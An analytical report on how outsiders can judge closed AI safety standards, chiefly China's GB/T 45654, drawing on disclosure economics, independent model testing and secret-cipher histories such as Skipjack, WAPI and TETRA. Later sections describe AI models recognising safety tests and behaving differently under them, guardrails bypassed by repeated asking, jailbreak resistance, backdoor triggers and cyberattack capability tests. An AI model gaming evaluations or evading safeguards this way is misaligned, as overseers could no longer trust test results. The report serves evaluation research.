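Governments that trust a rival country's models least have the most to gain from reading the standard used to test them. If an observer believes that only 20% of those models are safe, a pass under a standard known to be strict would raise the probability they assign to a model being safe to 69%. If they can't tell whether the standard is strict or lax, a pass would raise it only to 34%. For an observer who starts at 90%, the corresponding figures are 99% and 95%.

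### Silence as evidence

The observer in the example ignores the fact that somebody chose not to publish the standard, which is itself evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) offers a theory of how to interpret such silence, illustrated by a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. A label that promises at least six apples then means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have made more money by promising seven. Buyers conclude that a box with no label is empty. They assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, so a seller who understands this discloses everything.

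Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, it adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever is missing is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to show everything.

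*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford lecture by Smith, breaks this reasoning into steps. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everybody between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to 2.0, because in any silent group with different grades somebody is above the average.

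If the same logic held for standards, an outsider could assume that any withheld standard was as weak as possible. The observer in the example would then assume the standard was lax, instead of treating strict and lax as equally likely, and a pass would be worth 64%. But this assumption can mislead. The final text of GB/T 45652 added many requirements to the draft, although it made some of the tests optional. While that text was hard to find, an observer who assumed the worst would have guessed that the standard had been weakened.

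Unravelling depends on several conditions, most of which are doubtful for unpublished standards. One is that disclosure is free. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosure has a cost, such as the expense of proving the information or the harm from letting competitors see it. Only those whose news is good enough to justify the cost then disclose it. If revealing a grade costs a student the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 stay silent, and their average is 2.3. Silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer implies the lowest possible grade. If the cost reaches a full grade point, nobody reveals their grade, and silence carries no information.

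The cost of disclosure may also fall with time. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on this model, Zhu suggests that this could explain why companies report some figures late, since news that wasn't worth disclosing at first becomes worth disclosing as the cost falls. The late upload of GB/T 45654 would fit this pattern if the publisher wanted a head start for its paper edition, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

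Disclosure costs don't always lead to silence, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models parties whose costs are private and vary from case to case. It finds that everybody may still disclose if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because outsiders would group a silent party with the worst cases. Fitting the model to companies' earnings forecasts, the paper finds a good deal of voluntarily disclosed bad news and strong support for costs that outsiders can't see. Silence is then harder for an outsider to interpret, because its meaning depends on a cost that only the silent party knows.

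The audience must also know that the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. If one student in five hasn't received any grades and can't prove it, students with grades below about 2.6 can hide among them, and roughly 45% of the silent students have nothing to report.

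According to the regulator, some of the Chinese AI tests that outsiders can't find, such as regular checks for backdoors, aren't in place yet. The fact that outsiders can't find them is therefore no sign that the authorities are hiding weak tests.

Smith adds that the same result follows if the silent party doesn't care what the audience thinks. This may be the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions from the silence of China's standards bodies. They write for Chinese companies and regulators, and the opinion of a researcher in Washington may not matter to them. A Chinese developer with foreign customers, however, has good reason to want their trust. It can't be blamed for the missing text, which it isn't entitled to publish, but it knows its own test results. If it advertises its compliance but won't disclose its score, scepticism is much more reasonable.

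Real audiences often trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got feedback after each round. Foreign observers of AI standards get very little such feedback. They may wait a year to learn what a withheld text contained, if they learn it at all.

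Parties can also agree beforehand on what silence will mean. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an auditor who reveals some findings and withholds others. Because the manager under audit knows which findings the auditor would reveal, the auditor's silence is informative. In one worked example, this policy cuts the auditor's expected loss by about 11% compared with saying nothing. An attester of AI systems could likewise announce in advance that it will publish every serious failure, so that a year without an announcement would be some evidence that it had found none.

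### What may reasonably stay secret

Some secrecy makes a test better. If the authorities behind the strict standard publish every question in it, developers can train their models on those questions. A model that would help a stranger build a bomb may then learn to refuse the listed requests while still answering similar ones. If 80% of unsafe models now pass instead of 10%, a pass raises the confidence of an observer who can read the whole test to only 63%, compared with 76% for one who can't tell whether the standard is strict or lax.

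Publishing a test's questions also makes it easier to cheat without training the model on them, because anyone can recognise a test whose prompts are on a public website. The model itself may recognise the test, as in the incidents that TC260's Framework 3.0 cites.

This argument supports keeping questions from the party that takes the test, so it doesn't support the arrangement in GB/T 45654, under which each provider assembles its own question banks. Outsiders can't see the questions, but the company that might want to train on them wrote them. Secrecy is much easier to justify for any question banks that regulators keep for spot checks, provided that companies can't see them.

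Other questions are dangerous in themselves. To find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a tester needs detailed questions about the difficult steps and a key with the correct answers. The key would be useful to the people the test is meant to stop, and it will probably be just as useful to them in ten years. A test of whether a model can exploit an unrepaired software flaw also reveals the flaw, but most of the danger passes once the maker has repaired it and users have updated, and the testers can then publish. A fixed delay before publication therefore makes sense for many cybersecurity questions but few biological ones.

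Neither reason justifies withholding the rule. The rule specifies which dangers a developer must test for, how many questions the test needs, who writes and grades them, and what score is enough. A requirement that a model refuse 95% of requests for help with biological weapons wouldn't help a terrorist make one. It could help a developer cheat only by revealing which subjects to prepare, and if that preparation makes the model refuse such requests in general, the standard has achieved its purpose. Driving tests similarly use public traffic rules, with a route the examiner chooses on the day.

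The rule should also specify how many times a developer may retake the test. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing and the developer can make five independent attempts in private, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. A pass under the strict standard then brings confidence that the model is safe to 79% instead of 93%, even though no question has leaked and the pass mark hasn't changed.

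A very specific rule can be hard to distinguish from a test item. A list of forbidden keywords sets out part of what a service must block, but it also shows users which words to avoid. A rule that names particular pathogens and laboratory techniques could point a reader to the most promising ones. In such cases the authorities can publish the general rule and the pass mark, and either show the sensitive annex only to an attester or use cryptographic methods to prove that they haven't secretly changed it.

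## Testing the models when the standard cannot be read

An outsider who can't read a safety standard can still ask the model questions and judge the answers. GB/T 45654 is a good standard to try this with, because its text has been public since June 2025 but every company keeps its own test questions. An outsider therefore knows the rules of the test but has to write the questions.

### Repeating the test in GB/T 45654

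According to CSET's translation of the standard, an assessor starts the main test by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random from the provider's question bank, putting them to the model and having people judge the answers. The assessor also uses software, such as keyword filters, to judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks on the standard's list.

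Two smaller tests measure how often the model refuses to answer, each using at least 300 questions drawn by the assessor. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions.

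An outsider can follow the same procedure with substitute questions. Suppose a model answers 920 of 1,000 questions safely. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. On a much larger set of similar questions, the model would probably score between 90.3% and 93.7%, a range just above the pass mark. The refusal tests are less precise because they use fewer questions. A model that would refuse 93% of a very large set has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300.

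The larger unknown is whether the substitute questions resemble the provider's. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing and so benefits if buyers worry about untested models. In separate measurements, DeepSeek V3.2 Exp gave safe responses 94% of the time and resisted 87% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. If both figures came from question banks under GB/T 45654, the same model would pass with one bank and fail with the other. The seven-point gap is about four times the sampling error in the example.

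For other models the choice mattered less. MiniMax M2 scored at least 99% on both measures, while Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 87% and 32%, both below the Chinese pass mark. Holistic AI was not applying the Chinese standard, so these scores don't show whether the models comply with it, but they suggest a sensible method. An outsider can write several question banks, ranging from blunt to deceptive. A model that passes them all would probably pass the provider's bank too, and a model that fails them all should worry people whatever the provider's bank contains. The official questions matter most for models that pass some banks and fail others.

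Grading is another source of error, because an outsider also has to write the rules for recognising a risky answer. If a stricter grader rejects 25 more answers from the model that scored 920 out of 1,000, its score falls to 89.5% and it fails.

### What open weights add

Chatbot websites often filter out some of a model's answers before users see them. The 90% rule in GB/T 45654 applies to the answers before filtering, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. Someone who tests through the website could therefore pass a model that would fail without its filters. A tester can download an open-weight model and run it without the filters, which is closer to the official test.

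If testers download the model and run it on their own computers, a dishonest developer can't recognize them and arrange for better answers. The developer also can't change the downloaded copy later, so a second tester can check the first one's results on exactly the same model.

A poor result on a downloaded model still doesn't prove that the developer broke the standard. GB/T 45654 covers organisations that provide services to the public through an interactive or programmable interface, and it is doubtful whether posting a file of weights counts. The developer may also run a different version in its Chinese app. To accuse the developer of non-compliance, the tester would need evidence that the downloaded version and the app version are the same, such as nearly identical answers to a long list of unusual prompts.

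Many of the checks in GB/T 45654 don't involve questioning the model at all. The table shows which of them an outsider can repeat.

| Check in GB/T 45654 | What the assessor looks for | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 90% safe, in a manual and an automatic check | Yes, with substitute questions |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Yes, with substitute questions |
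| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused | Yes, with substitute questions |
| Users' control over their data | An easy way to stop the provider training on their input, for example within four clicks | Yes, in the app |
| Complaints | A working channel for users | Partly; the handling records are internal |
| Content of the training data | At least 96% acceptable in a manual check and 98% in an automatic one | No, only with the data |
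| Backdoors | Records that the developer looked for them and dealt with any it found | No, only with the records |
| Important updates | A record of a new safety assessment after each one | No, only with the records |

A provider must also meet the requirements in the lower half of the table, so an outsider can show that a service probably fails the standard but not that it passes. The outsider can still establish a good deal about the part that users experience.

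### The government test of Kimi K3

Governments have mostly tested Chinese models for dangers that GB/T 45654 doesn't mention. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. One week later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from a joint test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in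 June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which attackers can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

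With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide to how Kimi K3 compares with other models. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

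The finding most relevant to a safety commitment is that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Outsiders can learn that without reading a Chinese standard, but it doesn't show that Moonshot AI broke one. GB/T 45654 doesn't list help with cyberattacks by name among its 31 risks. An assessor might include it under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but Kimi K3 could quite possibly help a user write an exploit and still pass an assessment.

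Both institutes belong to governments that compete with China, and the US government, which runs CAISI, has the larger stake in the result. In an article on China's AI safety institute, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described CAISI as the rebranded US AI Safety Institute and pointed to the American administration's emphasis on AI opportunity over safety and to hawkish attitudes in both countries. A report that American models are well ahead suits such an administration. The testers also switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full abilities. This is a fair way to compare capabilities, but the assessment therefore does not test whether the American safeguards would have stopped the same attacks.

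Others can check some of the institutes' results. Moonshot AI later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and ExploitBench is public. Moonshot AI, or a university with enough computing power, could rerun the ExploitBench test and publish a different figure if it got one. This is a strong reason to trust the 32%, but it doesn't apply to tests of closed models with private questions.

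### DeepSeek and the cost of asking twice

UK AISI has also measured how far open-weight models in general lag behind closed ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the institute's first public analysis of this gap in cyber abilities included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose closed models compete with both. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* reports that the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven, and that open models often ship without comparable safety testing. Tests of closed models can therefore give outsiders some warning of what the next open-weight models will be able to do, but little time to prepare.

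According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, UK AISI also found in July 2026 that users could get round DeepSeek's guardrails on cybersecurity just by asking again. This affects how to interpret the pass marks in GB/T 45654, which don't specify how often a tester must repeat a question. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the model instead always refuses 95% of the questions and always answers the other 5%, asking again makes no difference. Both models would score about 95% on a test that asks each question once. An outsider with the weights can tell them apart by asking each question a hundred times.

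### Tests from inside China

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares Chinese and foreign models on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the results as a Risk Index for each area. Over the previous year, the highest index on record had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, the cyberattack index rose early and then fell.

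The headline of the next report listed by Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in May 2026, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and announced in its 12 August update that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a "key threshold". This is much larger than the earlier increases of 17% to 50% in a whole year. The direction of the change is more believable than its size. Some of the rise may come from the new version of the platform, since an index can jump when the tests or the scale change. Even if the tests stayed the same, a tripled index doesn't mean that a catastrophe is three times as likely.

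Concordia AI wants governments and companies to pay more attention to such risks, so rising indices support its case. But a Beijing organisation has little to gain from reporting that two American model families were safer than several Chinese ones. That makes the finding more credible than it would be if CAISI had published it.

Chinese researchers have tested for frontier risks in other work too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its experiments include models that try to persuade other models, agents that change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, and attempts at self-replication with limited resources. Most of these subjects are missing from GB/T 45654, but at least some researchers in China know how to write tests for them.

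State-affiliated testers have also found serious problems, but outsiders often can't tell in which models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which drafted the industry standard on AI risk management, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT's tests identified high risks in Chinese models, but most of the results are anonymous. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and anonymity probably makes them more willing. But it also means that foreign readers learn that some Chinese models are unsafe and can't connect this to any particular developer's commitment.

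### How many developers publish results

Outside tests matter more if developers publish few of their own. China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports an October 2026 count by the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 models had such a result at or before launch.

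SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 apparently had some disclosure but no result for the specific model. The count gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship, so 3.6% may understate how much developers publish about the most-used models. It also goes back to 2021, well before GB/T 45654 existed.

These figures cover only published test results. Companies may also have run private tests, and for many services they almost certainly did, because registration in China requires a safety self-assessment. Those scores are in company or government files, so an outsider who requests them is asking for a document the developer already has.

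So few developers publish results that the absence of results for any one model says little about its safety. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of models are safe. Even if all 31 releases with published results were safe, 58.5% of the remaining 826 would be too. An observer who learns that a developer published nothing should therefore lower their confidence in the model's safety by only 1.5 percentage points. The absence of results would be a much worse sign if most competitors published theirs.

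There seems to be no equivalent count of Western releases, so it is unclear how unusual 3.6% is. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades whole companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and it gives few companies good marks. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba and the American developer xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and France's Mistral got a D-. For risk assessment, the three leading American developers each got a C+, and all three Chinese developers and Mistral got an F.

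The grades suggest that the best American developers disclose much more than the Chinese ones, but that weaker Western developers are no better than their Chinese competitors. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing could still get a poor grade. A good grade doesn't mean full disclosure, since American developers also withhold some evidence.

The more useful disclosures describe how the developer ran the test, not just the score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what developers had published by November 2025. One entry covers tests of virology and molecular biology, an external evaluation by SecureBio, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and human experts' scores for comparison. These details help a reader judge whether the test was hard, which they cannot do if the developer says only that the model passed an unpublished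 national standard.

### When the model recognises the test

If a tester has the weights, the developer can't swap the model, but the model itself may behave differently during a test. Neo Research, an AI safety evaluation lab in Singapore, studied this with a version of an Anthropic test that places models in fictional scenarios threatening their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on recognising the test, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had risen from almost zero within a few months. Neo Research sells no rival model, but a safety lab benefits from evidence that ordinary tests are inadequate.

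How much this harms a test depends on the test's content. In a question bank like the one in GB/T 45654, a request for instructions to make a bomb looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so a model that refuses the tester will usually refuse the criminal too. Scenarios about shutdown or deception are much harder to make realistic, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says the real-world implications remain unclear.

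Testers can sometimes see from a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. During Neo Research's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A tester can set such cases aside or rewrite the scenario until the notes disappear, but this doesn't help if the model recognises the test without writing that down.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model gives 1,000 safe answers out of 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar questions. A service that receives a million such questions a day could still give up to 3,000 unsafe answers daily. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the model may misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase that the tester would never think to use.

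### Unreleased models and unknown motives

Tests of released models leave out any that a developer keeps for its own use, which may be the most dangerous. In July 2026, AI Under Heaven cited estimates that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months from a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which the newsletter called too powerful for public release. It also reported speculation that Chinese developers would soon stop releasing open models. In October, however, Concordia AI's newsletter wrote that China's new export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight". If Chinese developers did stop releasing weights, outsiders' tests would be much less reliable, and being unable to read a standard would matter more.

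A model's behaviour also reveals little about how its developer trained it. GB/T 45652 is largely about training data, so an outsider can't verify compliance with it by asking the model questions. Some good behaviour may even come from another company's training. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs at first built their models on Meta's Llama, and these models could inherit refusals that Meta had trained into Llama.

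For the same reason, a good test result doesn't show which rule, if any, the developer followed. CSET questions how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations in China, found that the leading labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, their models should do fairly well on the subjects regulators check, mainly political content and information security, and worse on dangers outside the standards. Kimi K3's willingness to attempt cyberattacks fits this pattern, but one model isn't enough to confirm it.

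Comparing models over time would give better evidence. Old open-weight models remain available, so a tester could put the same questions to Chinese models released before and after 1 November 2025, when GB/T 45654 took effect, and to foreign models from the same periods. If only the Chinese models improved, and mainly on the 31 listed risks, the standard would be a likely cause. If they showed no sudden improvement, the result would be harder to interpret, because Chinese companies had already been working through similar requirements in TC260-003 since early 2024.

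## Unpublished standards in encryption and telecommunications

China's closed AI standards are less than two years old, so outsiders have had little time to find out what they contain. In encryption, governments and standards bodies have asked people since the 1990s to rely on several ciphers (methods of scrambling messages) whose designs were secret. Some of those designs later became public, so we can compare what outsiders could work out at the time with what the published designs showed.

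### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers judge such secrecy by a rule that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, in a study of military ciphers. Under this rule, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret value that its users choose. Users can change a leaked key in minutes, but they can't quickly replace the design of thousands of machines.

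A key also makes part of a cipher's strength measurable. A key of N bits has 2^N possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

The designers of GSM, the digital mobile phone system of the 1990s, kept its ciphers secret, and researchers later found serious weaknesses in them. For the third and fourth generations of mobile networks, designers instead developed all the ciphers in public, as *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017) notes.

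The principle rules out only designs that must stay secret to be secure. It doesn't require anyone to publish a design, so a cipher can satisfy it and still be secret, as the American government argued about Skipjack.

### Skipjack and its five reviewers

In April 1993 the US government announced a scheme to encrypt sensitive but unclassified communications while still letting police with legal authority decrypt them. The scheme used a device that became known as the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and the government classified the design as secret and barred foreigners from seeing it.

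To reassure the public, the president promised to let respected outside experts study the Skipjack cipher and publish their findings. Five accepted, from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes their review. At a three-day meeting in June, the cipher's designer explained the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how its staff had tried to break it. Over the next few weeks, Denning ran statistical tests at the NSA with help from its programmers, while Kent, another reviewer, compared Skipjack with classified ciphers he already knew. The group met for three more days in July and published its report a week later.

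The reviewers considered an attacker who tries every key. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES, the public American standard of the time, so it had 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 halvings) for breaking Skipjack this way to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. The reviewers found no significant risk of a faster attack and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

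The government had other reasons for keeping the design secret. A company could have used it to build compatible devices that left out the police access. Publication would also have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information.

The reviewers acknowledged that they didn't have time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's own, so they concentrated on checking how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Their confidence therefore rested partly on work by the agency whose product they were judging. Anyone who thought the NSA could hide a weakness from the five reviewers had little reason to change their mind.

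The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and the reviewers' judgement of the cipher held up. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack was faster than trying every key, but they couldn't extend it to the full cipher. That one-round margin is thinner than a lay reader would expect from the phrase "no significant risk".

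In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the system's mechanism for police access and still use its cipher, Skipjack. This was the system's worst failure, and it was in a part that the reviewers had put off for a later report. Blaze found it by experimenting with a device, four years before the government published Skipjack. His experiments revealed more about whether the scheme worked than the reviewers' access to the secret text had.

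### WAPI and the trade dispute

In late 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, from 1 June 2004. WAPI was part of a mandatory national standard, GB 15629.11-2003. Its developers said it would repair security flaws in Wi-Fi, but Channel Insider reported in December 2003 that they had given chip makers outside China no details of the encryption algorithm. According to *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer 2005), foreign firms could gain access only by negotiating a licence with one of about two dozen Chinese firms chosen by the government, some of them potential competitors.

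Because the cipher was unpublished, foreigners could not test the claim that it was more secure. They could see who stood to gain from the arrangement, and the dispute was mostly about that. Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. The US trade representative and the secretaries of state and commerce wrote to a Chinese vice premier, objecting that the licences could force foreign firms to hand over technology and that the rule seemed to break China's trade commitments. In April, after talks between the two governments, China suspended the requirement indefinitely. In *WAPI*, Gao describes the affair as a dispute between competing industrial coalitions in China and the United States.

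China declassified the cipher, then called SMS4, in January 2006, according to a mailing-list message by Marcos el Ruptor (2006), but Tse, in an internet draft, dates its first publication to the 2003 standard. The most likely explanation is that the standard required the cipher without describing how it worked, since foreign chip makers knew the standard's number but did not have the algorithm.

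Publication didn't settle whether the cipher was secure. In June 2006 the Berkeley cryptographer Wagner (2006) wrote in *Chinese WAPI protocol?* that specialists had hardly analysed WAPI and that its cipher had received far less scrutiny than AES, the American standard that replaced DES. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI that year. Only eight of its 25 members supported the standard, according to China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected*.

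Tse reports that the cipher itself was renamed SM4 in 2012, became a Chinese national standard in 2016 and entered an ISO standard in 2017. Cryptographers broke a slightly modified version, which is a reason for caution but not a break of SM4 itself. Foreigners who suspected in 2003 that China was using the standard to help its own industry had good evidence. Those who inferred from the secrecy that the cipher was weak were probably wrong, but ISO accepted it only after 11 years of public study, starting in 2006.

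WAPI also shows that a mandatory standard can have a secret part. A standard could comply with China's current 20-day publication rule and still refer to a test that another body does not publish. When China publishes its mandatory standard on AI agents, readers should look for such references.

### TETRA and the missing 48 bits

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, emergency services, armies, railways and power companies use around the world. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it in the 1990s and published most of it, but not the four encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, or the method radios and networks use to identify each other. According to *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), ETSI gave the algorithms to approved manufacturers that signed a non-disclosure agreement and promised to protect their products against reverse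 engineering, but not to the customers who relied on the radios.

ETSI intended TEA1 for general use worldwide, and manufacturers advertised it as having an 80-bit key. Meijer and colleagues at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue recovered the ciphers from a radio and found that TEA1 reduces its key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, roughly 280 trillion times fewer than an 80-bit key allows. The researchers could find the right one in under a minute on an ordinary laptop.

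The reduction was deliberate. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, said that the designers had to satisfy export controls and that governments would not have allowed the export of a cipher with a full 80 bits of strength. He was reluctant to call the reduction a backdoor. The manufacturers knew about it, and an ETSI spokeswoman said they could have advised their customers.

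Murgatroyd also argued that buyers could have guessed, because the existence of several ciphers implied that some were stronger than others. This argument has some merit. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European public safety services and TEA3 for similar services elsewhere, so an alert customer might well have concluded that TEA1 was the weakest. But many customers heard only about the product they were allowed to buy, and even an alert customer could not have guessed how much weaker TEA1 was. Similarly, an outsider may have good reason to think a closed AI standard is lax without knowing whether it is slightly lax or useless.

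The secrecy of parts of TETRA also seems to have discouraged research on the parts that were public, as Meijer and colleagues suspect. They reported five vulnerabilities, and researchers could have found one of the most severe without seeing the ciphers. Murgatroyd agreed that every flaw except the one in TEA1 lay in the published protocol. Outsiders could similarly neglect GB/T 45654, whose text they can study and criticize even though companies keep their test questions private.

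### An assurance about TEA3

The researchers also noticed an odd component in TEA3, but did not feel qualified to analyse it. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who replied that it did not weaken the cipher. This answer was unlikely to convince a sceptic, since governments had also recommended keeping the ciphers secret. One cryptographer told Zero Day that the component "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within a year.

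Independent researchers have so far come closer to the government's view. Gregor Leander of Ruhr University Bochum examined the component with colleagues and called it very poorly done, but they found no way to exploit it. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* later showed that part of the cipher splits into two smaller parts, a second peculiarity that at first glance hints at an intentional weakness. The paper found no way to turn this into a practical attack either. The British cryptographers were probably telling the truth, but outsiders had no good reason to believe them until independent researchers could read the design.

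### ETSI opens the ciphers

ETSI had already written three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and at first meant to keep them secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended secrecy, but conceded that ETSI could decide otherwise. Criticism from security experts, customers and some of ETSI's own members led to a vote. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that about 30 member organisations agreed in October 2023 to publish all seven ciphers, the original four of which had been secret for more than 25 years. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny lets people find and repair flaws before a cipher is widely used.

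*Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* describes TEA7, one of the new ciphers, as obviously weakened, like TEA1 and TEA4. Governments may still have good reasons to want a weaker cipher for export, but a power company can now learn of the weakness before it buys the radios.

Parts of the wider system remained closed. Murgatroyd had advised users with high security needs to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from sender to receiver. In August 2025, Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* drew attention to a new finding by the Midnight Blue researchers that at least one version of the end-to-end encryption ETSI endorses has a similar weakness. According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, Murgatroyd, by then the committee's former chair, said that suppliers and customers agree on the algorithm and key,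 and that ETSI doesn't know what key lengths they use. So even a standards body that publishes everything it has may be unable to tell the public how secure a particular radio is.

### How typical are these cases?

We can't tell from these cases how often closed standards are weak, because the ones that fail get most of the attention. For example, Meijer and colleagues support their warning about secrecy with the GSM ciphers, related ciphers in satellite phones and the rigged equipment of the Swiss company Crypto AG. These are fair examples, but a closed cipher that worked well would not have been included.

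The distortion can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 closed ciphers are seriously weak, and that 15 of the weak ones but only 4 of the 80 sound ones become well known. About 79% of the 19 well-known ciphers would then be weak, compared with 20% of all closed ciphers.

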